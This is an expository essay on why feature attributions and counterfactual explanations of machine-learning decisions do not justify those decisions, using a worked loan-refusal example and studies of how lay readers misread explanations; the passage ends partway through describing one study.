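# How Non-Technical Users Read Model Explanations as Justifications of Decisions

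## What a model explanation says and what a justification says

A machine-learning model turns inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and payment record, into an output, such as a score. Many models contain so many internal numbers that nobody can tell from them why one applicant scored lower than another. Researchers have therefore written programs that produce model explanations, which are outputs meant to show why a model gave a particular result. An explanation may be a list of influential inputs, a highlighted image or a few sentences of text. The field is called explainable AI, or XAI.

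A justification is an account of why a decision is right, permitted or fair by some standard, whether legal, clinical, moral or institutional. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation, which informs people about what happened in the process that led to a decision, from a justification, which offers reasons that the affected person could find reasonable. The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly ask that an algorithm enable people to understand why its decision is correct.

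Everyday speech blurs explanation and justification because "why" can ask for either. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who asks why planets are spherical wants to know how they became so, which physics can answer, while someone who asks why ball bearings are spherical wants to know what purpose the designer had in making them round. A borrower who asks the bank "why?" could mean either, and the bank's software can usually answer only the first kind of question. Clinicians, judges, regulators and borrowers often take that answer as if it were the second kind. This is a normative reading, in which people take a description of how a model behaved as a claim that the decision was right.

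### The main kinds of explanation and the people who built them

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it moved the model's output from a reference value. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is the amount by which profit rises when that employee joins a group, averaged over all the groups the employee could join. In SHAP, the inputs take the place of the employees and the model's output replaces the profit. LIME, an older method published by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and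 Carlos Guestrin in 2016, feeds the model slightly altered copies of one case and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs.

A saliency map does a similar job for pictures, using an overlay to mark the regions to which the model's output was most sensitive. In the version that Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman published in 2013, the program colours each pixel according to how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

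Lundberg and Lee hoped that such tools would give users an appropriate level of trust, show how to improve a model and help people understand the process it models. In practice, the first users were engineers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) described machine-learning research of the time as concerned mainly with debugging and with showing programmers and researchers which features mattered. An attribution works well for that purpose. An engineer who discovers that a loan model relies heavily on the application's file number has found a fault, and can fix it without having a view on who deserves a loan.

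Explanation tools were developed mostly for debugging, but Wachter and colleagues proposed the counterfactual explanation for the people affected by a decision. It states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They intended such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

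Written rationales look more like justifications than other kinds of model explanation do. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proposed training models on example cases that a human expert has given both the correct decision and a reason, such as "insufficient salary". Such datasets were not readily available, so the paper tested the idea on two synthetic ones, about tic-tac-toe and loan repayment. The method combines each decision and its reason into a single label, which the model learns to predict. If a bank used this method, the reasons would read like a loan officer's because a loan officer had written them. But the model would select both the decision and the reason from patterns in earlier cases, and the reason need not refer to any input the model used. Language models compose their rationales freely, and many also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before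 the answer. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation of any kind reflects what the model computed, and a fluent rationale can have very little of it.

### One refused loan, worked through

In this invented example, a bank's model scores loan applicants using only whether they have missed a payment and whether their credit history is long or short. The bank lends to applicants who score 0.50 or above.

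| Missed payment | Credit history | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Long | 0.60 | Approval |
| Yes | Long | 0.40 | Refusal |
| No | Short | 0.45 | Refusal |
| Yes | Short | 0.38 | Refusal |

The last row shows the applicant, and the first row shows the reference applicant, against whom the method compares everyone else. The gap between them is 0.22, which the Shapley value divides between the missed payment and the short history.

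Write v(A) for the score of someone who shares feature A with the applicant and is otherwise like the reference applicant, and v(none) for the reference score itself. With two features, A and B, the attribution for A is:

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding A to a clean record. The second is the effect of adding A when B is already there. The formula averages them because there are two orders in which the features can arrive and no ground for preferring one. For the loan:

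φ(missed payment) = ½ (0.40 − 0.60) + ½ (0.38 − 0.45) = −0.100 − 0.035 = −0.135

φ(short history) = ½ (0.45 − 0.60) + ½ (0.38 − 0.40) = −0.075 − 0.010 = −0.085

The two values add up to −0.22, which is exactly the gap. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they proved that only Shapley values combine it with two other conditions they considered desirable. With more features, the average covers every possible order of adding them. The computation grows exponentially with the number of features, so software usually samples the orders or exploits the model's structure. The two values here are a valid description of the score.

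The bank would have refused this applicant even without the missed payment, because the model gives a score of 0.45 for a clean payment record and the same short history. The applicant could conclude otherwise from the attributions. The missed payment has an attribution of −0.135, and adding 0.135 back to the actual score of 0.38 gives 0.515, which is above the cut-off. But that attribution is an average of two effects, −0.20 for a person with a long history and −0.07 for a person with a short one. This applicant has a short history, so removing the missed payment raises the score by only 0.07.

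In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) trace the difficulty to the fact that attributions divide up a score, while the applicant cares about the decision. In one of their examples, the feature with the largest weight (10, against 6 for each of the other two) has no influence on the decision, because the other two already carry the score past the threshold. Similarly, if the bank had set its loan cut-off at 0.39, the attributions would be identical, but fixing either problem alone would have led to approval.

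The attributions also depend on the reference applicant. Chen and colleagues warn that this choice heavily influences the results and that the criteria for it can be unclear. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has no missed payment and a short history, the gap shrinks to 0.07, the missed payment accounts for all of it, and the short history's attribution drops to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar two-feature case and conclude that both answers are valid because each belongs to a different comparison. A borrower who sees only one list cannot know that the other exists.

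A counterfactual explanation avoids the arithmetic trap. Let x be the applicant's actual inputs, x′ a changed version of them, f the model and d a measure of distance. The search is for the nearest input with the desired output:

choose x′ to minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.50

Wachter and colleagues search by minimising λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the score they want. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises differing from the real applicant. They raise the weight λ until the result is close enough to the target. Their distance adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by that input's typical spread in the data. With two yes-or-no inputs, counting the changes is enough. Changing one input gives 0.45 or 0.40, which both fail, while changing both gives 0.60, which is approved. So the nearest approval requires both a clean payment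 record and a long history.

This also meets the stricter test that Fernández-Loría and colleagues set for explaining a decision, which is that changing all the features in the set flips the outcome but changing only some of them does not. It is nearly useless as advice, because nobody can acquire a long credit history by next month. Fernández-Loría and colleagues allow for this by letting the user weight each change by how hard it is to make, so that the search tries changes a person could make first, but in this case there are none.

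### Questions the calculation does not touch

Suppose the applicant avoids the trap and understands every figure correctly. There is still a good deal that neither method can settle.

A model explanation doesn't show whether missed payments cause people to default. The calculation changes an input value and measures how the score moves. Chen and colleagues describe this as an intervention on the numbers going into the model, which leaves the real-world facts behind those numbers unchanged. Missed payments may lead to default, or illness may lead to both. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a borrower whose defaults came from a short-term health problem and who has paid on time ever since. That borrower would get the same attribution as a habitual late payer with the same record.

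A justification also has to show that the decision-maker was allowed to use the factor. A short credit history is often a sign of youth, and a bank may or may not be free to hold that against someone. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network on law-school records to predict first-year grades. For some students, the nearest input with an average predicted grade was one in which the student's recorded race had changed from black to white. This is valuable evidence that the prediction depended on race, but they note that it does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because circumstances can justify using the attribute. The search for the nearest input does not take the law into account, so someone has to apply it separately.

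The bank also chooses the cut-off. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a lender might accept a fairly risky borrower at a high interest rate, so the cut-off reflects costs and benefits that are not part of the prediction. The attributions ignore the 0.50 cut-off, and the other method takes it as given. Tajouri and colleagues observe that an applicant who learns of a cut-off may still not understand who set it or why they chose that value.

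Finally, the list of attributions has a line for each input, but it doesn't show who bought the model, who chose the reference applicant or who decided that a score below 0.50 means no loan.

### The same refusal, justified

A justification of the refusal would have to take up exactly these matters. The bank might write:

> We refused your application because our lending policy rules out loans to applicants who score below 0.50. We set that cut-off because about one in six of our past borrowers below it failed to repay, and we think it wrong to put people at that risk of a debt they cannot repay. We count missed payments and a short credit history because borrowers with either one defaulted more often than others on similar incomes. Our legal department reviewed both factors and concluded that the law allows us to use them. You told us that you missed the payment while you were in hospital.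 A loan officer accepted this and disregarded the missed payment, but your score would then have been 0.45, still below the cut-off. Maria Keller, our head of consumer lending, set the cut-off and is responsible for this refusal. If you write to her within thirty days, she will review the refusal and can reverse it.

The letter leaves out the attributions and doesn't need them. It uses one fact about the model, the 0.45, to support a claim about fair treatment. The applicant can dispute almost every sentence in the letter. The figure of one in six may be false, or it may be true but too cautious a standard. The lawyers may have got the law wrong. These objections would make no sense as a reply to "missed payment, −0.135", which the applicant could dispute only by saying that it was calculated incorrectly.

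People who give a justification may not mean it. Tajouri and colleagues describe an employer whose software rejects everyone living outside one wealthy district. The employer defends this as support for the local economy, but the real motive may be to keep out poorer or minority applicants. A model explanation can help test a justification. If the bank's letter names two factors and an attribution shows that the model depended on a third, the bank has more to explain. The model explanation then serves as evidence about the justification but does not replace it.

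### Trust, reliance and accountability

Research on how people respond to explanations uses three terms that writers do not always distinguish: trust, reliance and appropriate reliance. Trust is the belief that a system will help in a situation of uncertainty. Reliance is a behaviour, which experimenters can measure by how far a person's decision moves toward the system's output. A loan officer who would have given the applicant 0.58, sees the model's 0.38 and settles on 0.48 has moved halfway. That officer may distrust the model but follow it because the queue is long, or may trust it but overrule it this once. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows the system where it is right, or better than the person would be alone, and not otherwise. Hind and colleagues require that an explanation provide justification "that increases trust in the decision", but an explanation could do that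 as easily for a bad decision as for a good one.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. In the loan letter, that person is Maria Keller. Tajouri and colleagues adopt a definition from a study for the European Parliament, under which whoever is accountable must give justifications and may face sanctions if these are inadequate. Under that definition, an institution that provides only attributions has not yet begun to account for its decisions.

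### Who reads explanations, and what they want

Hind and colleagues sort the audience for explanations into four groups. Only one group, the people who build AI systems, usually has technical training. Builders want to know whether the system works as expected and how to improve it.

Physicians, judges, loan officers and others who use a system's recommendations to make decisions want reasons to trust the recommendation in front of them, and perhaps insight that will improve their later decisions. They know their own field well and have little patience for complicated explanations. Regulators want to establish that decisions are safe and fair across a whole population, so an account of the overall process and the training data may help them more than the details of any one case.

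Patients, defendants and loan applicants are decision subjects, the people a decision is about. They want to know whether they were treated fairly and what they could change to get a different result. They also need contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reviewed. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that these people ask why an outcome is "right" as well as how the system produced it, and that most current tools can explain only how it was produced.

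Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, found that published guidance on choosing an explanation method is written for data scientists, although the demand for explanations often comes from lay users. They used the technical literature to identify nine types of question that existing methods and basic documentation can answer. These cover the model's data, output, performance and general logic, why it made a given prediction and not another, and what would change the result or keep it the same. The set of questions an explanation can answer is its explanatory scope. The nine types do not include whether a lender should refuse someone a loan because of a score of 0.38.

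## The argument that describing a model does not justify its decision

A lender who could list every influence on a credit score might still have no answer for an applicant who asks whether the refusal was right. The argument for this conclusion runs as follows:

1. A faithful explanation is a true description of what the model computed.
2. A model can compute something discriminatory. A faithful explanation of that model would be true and the decision would still be wrong, so an explanation is not sufficient to justify a decision.
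3. People can sometimes show that a decision meets the relevant standard without describing how the model works, so an explanation is not necessary either.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that an explanation of a model is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify its decision. The first claim is very hard to fault. The second holds for some standards of justification and fails for others, and most of the serious disagreement is about this second claim.

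Programmers ran into the problem long before machine learning took over, in programs whose workings anyone could print out.

### Programs that printed their own rules

In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. A group at MIT built one called the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a small gap between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. William Swartout, a computer scientist there, gave the program routines that translated its code into English.

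Unlike most modern explanations, these printouts were faithful, because the routines worked directly from the code. But Swartout showed in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that they still puzzled doctors. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, three of the four actions on the printout were record-keeping. The other read "I SET THE FACTOR OF REDUCTION DUE TO MYXEDEMA TO 0.67", from which a doctor might guess that the program was about to lower the dose. Another printout described how the program set a similar factor to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10. It left out the medical reason, which is that high calcium and digitalis both encourage other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and this can be life-threatening.

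*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares a program that can describe its steps but not justify them to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cake turns out well, but the cook can't explain why any step is needed. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had asked medical students and fellows to run one such program and say their questions aloud, and he answered them himself. Some asked how the program had calculated a quantity, which its existing routines could explain. Some did not understand a term on the screen. Others wanted a justification, such as "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. He did not formally analyze the recordings, so they are evidence that users ask such questions but not of how often.

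His remedy was a second program, XPLAIN, which wrote the dosing program and kept a record of why it wrote each part. XPLAIN started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller and smaller goals until it reached basic operations. It drew on medical facts, such as that high calcium and too much digitalis can each cause a dangerous heart rhythm. It also drew on principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. When a doctor questioned a step, XPLAIN traced it back to the fact and the principle behind it, so the doctor could disagree with the principle.

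William Clancey made a similar complaint in 1983, when he was trying to teach medical students from the rules of MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics. His best-known example is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule leaves out the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. Only someone who knows this reason can judge when an infection is severe enough to risk stained teeth.

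Swartout could recover the reasons because people had put them in. A trained model contains no such reasons, because a fitting procedure sets its internal numbers to match past cases. Nobody at a bank decides how many points to deduct for a missed payment, for example. People do choose the data, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, and any justification has to draw on those choices.

Later writers kept Swartout's distinction but loosened his definition. For him, a justification had to show that a program's actions were reasonable by the principles of its field. Miller uses a broader definition from the computer scientists Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, in which a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe the process that led to it. The drawback is that this definition also admits reasons that somebody thinks up afterwards, whereas Swartout's justifications came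 from the record of how XPLAIN had built the program. Miller observes that if the aim is to make people trust a system, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause.

### A true account of a wrong decision

Human decisions, like those of computers, can be explained without being justified. Babic and colleagues imagine a man, John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and notify him, and because he can't be bothered to see his doctor. This explanation is complete and accurate, but it counts against him, since he has put other patients at risk to save himself some trouble.

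Philosophers call the considerations that moved John his motivating reasons, and those that count in favour of an action normative reasons. A justification requires normative reasons. Babic and colleagues doubt that tools such as SHAP and LIME provide even motivating reasons, because these tools only approximate the model after the fact. But the argument does not depend on that doubt, since John's explanation was perfect.

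They give the example of a program that ranks patients for donated organs by simple rules that anyone can read. It gives proper weight to legitimate factors, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. A patient who fully understood this program would trust it less.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, argues that people who see a model's rules tend to judge them by whether the connections make intuitive sense, and that intuition misleads in both directions. A factor that seems natural may be standing in for race, while one that seems absurd may predict the outcome well and harm nobody. Anyone who saw the red sports car on a list of factors would reject the program at once, and perhaps a list with no such oddity does lend the decision some support. But finding out whether a rule is defensible requires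 asking why the model has it. That depends on what the developers chose to predict, which data they used and what alternatives they rejected, so Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to document those choices.

Babic and colleagues give another example. During a flu outbreak, a hospital gives scarce treatment to the sickest patients, judging sickness by measures such as fever and lung capacity. It could give every patient it turns away the same unobjectionable explanation, that other people's readings were worse. But the hospital turns out to refuse Black patients four times as often as white patients. The policy may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the readings fail to pick up illness in Black patients. Each patient would get the same explanation in either case, so the explanation can't show whether the policy is justified.

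According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar distinction. Secrecy and complexity both stop people from understanding an algorithm, and better explanations might help with complexity at least. But Felten also listed two problems that better explanations do not remove: unreasonableness, where an algorithm uses sensible information and still reaches unfair decisions, and injustice, where people understand the algorithm and want to know how it is consistent with law or morality.

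### How an explanation can defeat a justification

An explanation can be enough to show that something was wrong, even though it cannot establish that a decision was right. If an employer claims that race played no part in its hiring, a single applicant who would have had an interview if she had been white casts serious doubt on that claim, but a thousand applicants for whom race made no difference would not prove it.

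Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. Employers had used an algorithm that took account of personality tests, and the case led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm has little to complain of unless he would have got an interview had he not scored badly on the test. Even if that counterfactual is true, he still has to show that he scored badly because of his illness and that the illness had little or no bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that it had not affected his performance, but another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no such evidence. The model explanation therefore provides one premise of the applicant's complaint, and the applicant has to find the others elsewhere.

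Some premises are also hard to find by searching the model. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if only their race were changed to white or only their sex to male, but would accept them if both were changed. Checking race and sex separately would miss this. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that the employer must not use, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check for each applicant. Applicants also do not choose which combinations they see, and an employer has an interest in disclosing those that look harmless. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

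*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) accepts that explanations can help uncover direct discrimination. But it warns that an explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave things out, which allows an institution to "fairwash" a model, making it look fairer than it is. An explanation in which nothing looks wrong is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair, especially if the institution chose the explanation.

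### Right decisions without an account of the model

People routinely justify relying on things they cannot explain, and paracetamol is the usual example. Babic and colleagues point out that researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain, and that people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Mattioli and colleagues argue more generally that a tool needs no justification of its own as long as its use is justified.

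For a model, the counterpart of a clinical trial is a test on cases that it has not seen. The developer computes the average error:

average error = (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output for test case i, yᵢ is the true result, L is the penalty for the difference between them, and n is the number of cases. The formula uses only the model's outputs, so it works equally well for a model that nobody understands. Huang and Grote explain that the result is a good estimate of how the model will perform in use if the test set is large enough and future cases come from the same population as the test cases.

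Researchers disagree about whether this is enough in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They identify Alex John London and Luciano Floridi as the two leading figures. London holds that accuracy matters more than explainability, since doctors often use treatments whose mechanism is unknown and a less accurate tool puts patients at risk. Floridi holds that explicability is a principle of medical AI ethics in its own right, alongside autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

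The best objection to London is that models often perform poorly in new settings. Blackman and Veerapen quote a paper about a model for detecting diabetic eye disease, which outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, the lighting was poor and many of the images were ungradable. According to this objection, the results of drug trials hold up much better in new settings. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can guard against the problem by comparing the patient with the people in the training data, which requires developers to be open about how they built and tested the model. An explanation of the output would not help much, because a wrong result can come with a sensible-looking explanation. This reply seems right about the patient's age or ethnicity, which a developer can document in advance, but it is less convincing about poor lighting, which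 no one may have thought to record.

Even if a model is reliable everywhere, that may not be enough to justify a decision. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who in 2021 defended reliability as a ground for trusting medical AI, held that it justifies a doctor in believing the result but does not by itself justify acting on it. A model may also reliably predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention the practice of using health costs as a measure of health needs. A model could predict costs accurately and still direct care away from people who need it, because a patient's costs do not always reflect how ill the patient is.

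Babic and colleagues accept that reliability is not enough and ask for a moral justification as well. They argue that this justification does not require an account of how the model works either, and their best analogy is an appeals court. A judge who reviews a trial verdict examines the reasons in the written opinion. It generally does not matter whether the trial judge sympathized with the police because of past work as a prosecutor. They concede, however, that evidence of a bribe would be relevant.

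That exception is more important than they allow. A bribe matters because the law governs how a judge reaches a verdict as well as whether the reasons in the opinion support it. Many standards for algorithms also cover both. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 people for kidneys, in which the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. They find it hard to see how anybody could justify this order. But they add that if a coin flip had decided each place, one could argue that the procedure was fair despite the result. Whether anyone could defend the same list would therefore depend on what had produced it.

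They also allow that a society may insist that race must never enter into such a decision, whatever the consequences. Nobody can verify that from the outcome alone, and removing race from the inputs is not enough, because a postcode can stand in for it. Somebody has to find out what the ranking depends on, and a model explanation is one way to do that. An explanation is unnecessary when the standard concerns results, such as how many patients survive, but checking a standard that rules out certain grounds for a decision takes some evidence about what the model used.

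### Discovery and justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, draws on the philosophy of science to reach a position similar to that of Babic and colleagues. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at an idea, from the context of justification, meaning what supports it. A chemist may guess the structure of a molecule in a daydream, but other chemists will accept it only if experiments support it. Górski applies the same distinction to courts. A judge may reach a decision through intuition or bias, but must then support it from legal sources. Nobody expects the judge to report which of their neurons fired, yet Górski thinks explanation tools often give borrowers a similar kind of account.

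Górski also compares credit scores to the opinions of expert witnesses. A Polish court may consult an expert on a technical matter and rarely departs from the expert's opinion, but it can't justify its ruling by simply stating that an expert has decided the matter. Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that uses a credit score. The bank should set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and connect them in an argument that the borrower and the supervising authorities can follow. He calls this "justifiable AI", and he reads EU law as already requiring it.

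The comparison with judges is persuasive about the form of a good answer. But the distinction between discovery and justification comes from science, where it works because a molecule has the same structure whatever the chemist dreamed. A bank's refusal can be wrong because of how the bank reached it. If the bank turned someone down because of her race, later finding a respectable ground that would also have supported the refusal is not a full defence. Górski still treats explanations as a way to uncover what happened in the context of discovery. On that view, a bank needs both an explanation and a justification, and the explanation serves as a check on the justification.

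The check becomes more important if machines write the justifications too. Górski suggests that a language model could in principle write them, given the details of the case and the output of an explanation tool. He acknowledges that the result might be only "seemingly convincing" and that such models invent facts, and he is working on adding a layer of logical rules to support them. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justification at all. They argue that no collection of facts can determine which ethical principle to put first, not even a survey of what most people believe, since a whole population can approve of a practice as wrong as slavery. A more practical worry is that a language model asked to defend a refusal will usually produce a defence, whether or not the refusal was defensible.

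Babic and colleagues admit that people can produce false justifications. They think the duty to justify a decision still checks power, because it forces the decision-maker to commit to a statement that others can examine. They also note that justifications may merely placate people and suppress criticism. Which of these happens depends largely on whether anyone can examine the statement.

### The model as a whole and the single case

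Huang and Grote divide the subject differently, using "justification" for whether it is defensible to use a model at all, for everyone it will affect. This depends on an epistemic question, whether the model is reliable, and on moral questions, including fairness and legitimacy. Ordinary people can't assess reliability, so experts have to do it, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have. The burden of proof falls on the developers and on the institution that uses the model.

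Huang and Grote use "contestable" in a narrower sense that applies only to individual decisions. A decision is contestable if the person affected receives information that would support a demand to revoke it. The burden falls on that person, who starts from the suspicion that something went wrong and faces an institution that may prefer not to find out. Huang and Grote therefore set a fairly low standard for this information. It has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but need not prove that the decision should be overturned.

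Separating effects on groups from effects on individuals is useful because a model may perform equally well for men and women and still treat one particular woman differently because of her sex. It may also harm a group as a whole without harming every member. A bank that has shown its model to be accurate and fair on average has therefore not yet justified its decision about a particular applicant.

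The answer owed to the applicant may still be a justification. Huang and Grote note that another philosopher, Dishaw, holds that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. This is closer to how people ordinarily use the word. The patient in the kidney queue wants to know why his own place is fair, and a report on the system's overall record would not satisfy him. His place could also be wrong even if the system is defensible, for instance because somebody typed in the wrong blood test. Huang and Grote observe that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect such data errors.

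Kate Vredenburgh (2022) defends a right to explanation. As Huang and Grote present it, the right rests on informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to work within a society's rules to reach one's goals and being able to contest decisions. Some critics think such a right would hold algorithms to a higher standard than service companies, public policy or even good scientific practice. Others, including Grote, doubt that lay people have the statistical and specialist knowledge to use the explanations. A third group accepts a right to explanation but thinks self-advocacy is not enough to ground it.

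Vredenburgh's view is compatible with the claim that explaining a decision does not justify it, since a bank can owe someone an explanation that doesn't justify its decision. But her view counts against the claim that explanations are unnecessary, because if the bank owes the applicant an explanation and withholds it, it has wronged her even if the refusal was sound. Babic and colleagues think a right to justification is what really matters to people, partly because giving reasons to someone who has lost out shows them respect. But a person who wants to test those reasons will often have to ask how the model behaved, as Behm did.

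### Why people expect reasons from a model

When a parent asks a child why they threw a rock through a window, the parent wants to know why the child thought this was acceptable. Describing how they bent down, picked up the rock and judged the distance would not be an adequate answer. Babic and colleagues use a scene like this to argue that people who ask for an explanation in everyday moral life usually want a justification. They suspect that people have carried this habit over to machines, and that people want to know a machine's motives, as they would a person's, before deciding whether to trust it.

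Psychologists have long known that people readily see motives in things that have none. Miller describes a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities when asked what they had seen. Miller calls this way of accounting for behaviour folk psychology, and he cites other researchers who expect people to want explanations of artificial agents in the same terms.

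Later work by the psychologist Bertram Malle, which Miller also reviews, suggests how this could lead to a normative reading. Malle found that people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, but explain intentional behaviour mostly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on. One can ask for a woman's reasons for choosing a book, but it would be odd to ask for her reasons for tripping over. Giving someone's reasons also presents them as having acted rationally. So if a borrower thinks of the model as making up its mind, "missed payment" will look like its reason for refusing, which somewhat suggests that refusing was sensible. This last step extends Malle's theory, which is about how people explain human behaviour.

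In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) apply the theory to explanation tools. They distinguish "why did this behavior manifest?" from "why is this behavior correct?" and address only the first question, which they find the common methods answer incompletely. To make sense of an action, people want to know what in the world influenced the actor, how the actor understood it, and what would have happened otherwise. Feature attribution shows what influenced the model but not how the model understood it.

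Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies a restaurant review, "Best Mexican I've ever had!", as positive and highlights the word "Mexican". A reader can't tell whether the program treated the word as a nationality or a type of food, but is likely to assume one or the other. Similarly, a borrower who sees "short credit history" might take it to mean "they think I am too young to be trusted" or "they have too little to go on", though the attribution supports neither interpretation. Jacovi and colleagues recommend stating the missing information explicitly and letting people test their guesses on further cases. This would give the borrower a better causal explanation, but she would still need a standard to judge it by.

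Jacovi and colleagues worked out these misreadings for an imagined reader and did not test them on people, but they cite an experiment by Upol Ehsan and colleagues (2021) that did involve people. Both computer-science students on an AI course and people without that training read human-like thinking into a system from its explanations. They still did so, though less, when the explanations contained nothing about why the decisions were justified, and they did so more when the explanations were in ordinary language.

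## Tests of what lay readers infer from an explanation

Several research groups have shown explanations to readers without technical training and tested what those readers inferred. The refused loan can illustrate the four types of mistake that matter most here.

| Misreading | What the borrower learns | What the borrower wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Local to global | The missed payment has an attribution of −0.135 | A missed payment costs every applicant about that much |
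| Association to cause | A clean record and a long history would have meant approval | Missed payments and short histories make people default |
| Attribution to advice | The missed payment has the largest negative number | Clearing the missed payment will secure the loan |
| Description to endorsement | The score came from a missed payment and a short history | The bank was right to refuse |

Experiments have measured the three factual misreadings. There is much less evidence on the normative reading, in which a reader goes from a description of the decision to endorsing it. One experiment with 83 people comes close to testing this step and two other studies are relevant, but none of the three separates it from a factual mistake about the model.

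### From one applicant to the whole model

People often think they understand how a complicated thing works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion about a model.

Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. The screen listed 16 loan requests with a predicted risk of default for each, and coloured the entries red or blue according to whether their Shapley values raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people worked under a researcher's supervision, and 107 crowd workers did the task alone online. After exploring the table, participants wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw their results.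 At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs.

The supervised group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the model's predictions, and at 4.75 after seeing the Shapley values. Writing an explanation and answering the questions barely changed this rating. It fell only when people saw their results, to 3.64, which was lower than before they saw any explanation. In the supervised group, the rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 when people had to write an explanation, and ended at 3.73.

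Only the supervised group behaved as Rozenblit and Keil would have predicted. Anyone who learns that they got three of eight answers right will probably feel less sure, so the online group's late drop in confidence is weaker evidence of an illusion. The online result may still be closer to ordinary use, because a loan officer who reads explanations at work does not get a test result afterwards.

The low scores reflect how hard it is to infer a general rule from single cases. In the refused-loan example, a missed payment counts far more against someone with a long credit history than someone with a short one, and one applicant's list of attributions does not show this. Chromik and colleagues asked six of the supervised participants to think aloud. All six realised that the inputs affected one another, but they often misjudged how much. Some settled on rules such as "self-employed in rural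 areas are high risk" and missed that another input, such as gender, also made a difference.

### Answers that the explanation did not contain

A reader can understand everything in an explanation and still not notice what is missing from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested the two abilities separately. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease:

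- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall
- a coloured map of how one person's prediction changed with two of the inputs
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, printed as a decision tree or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The models were simple enough that the researchers could be certain the explanations were faithful.

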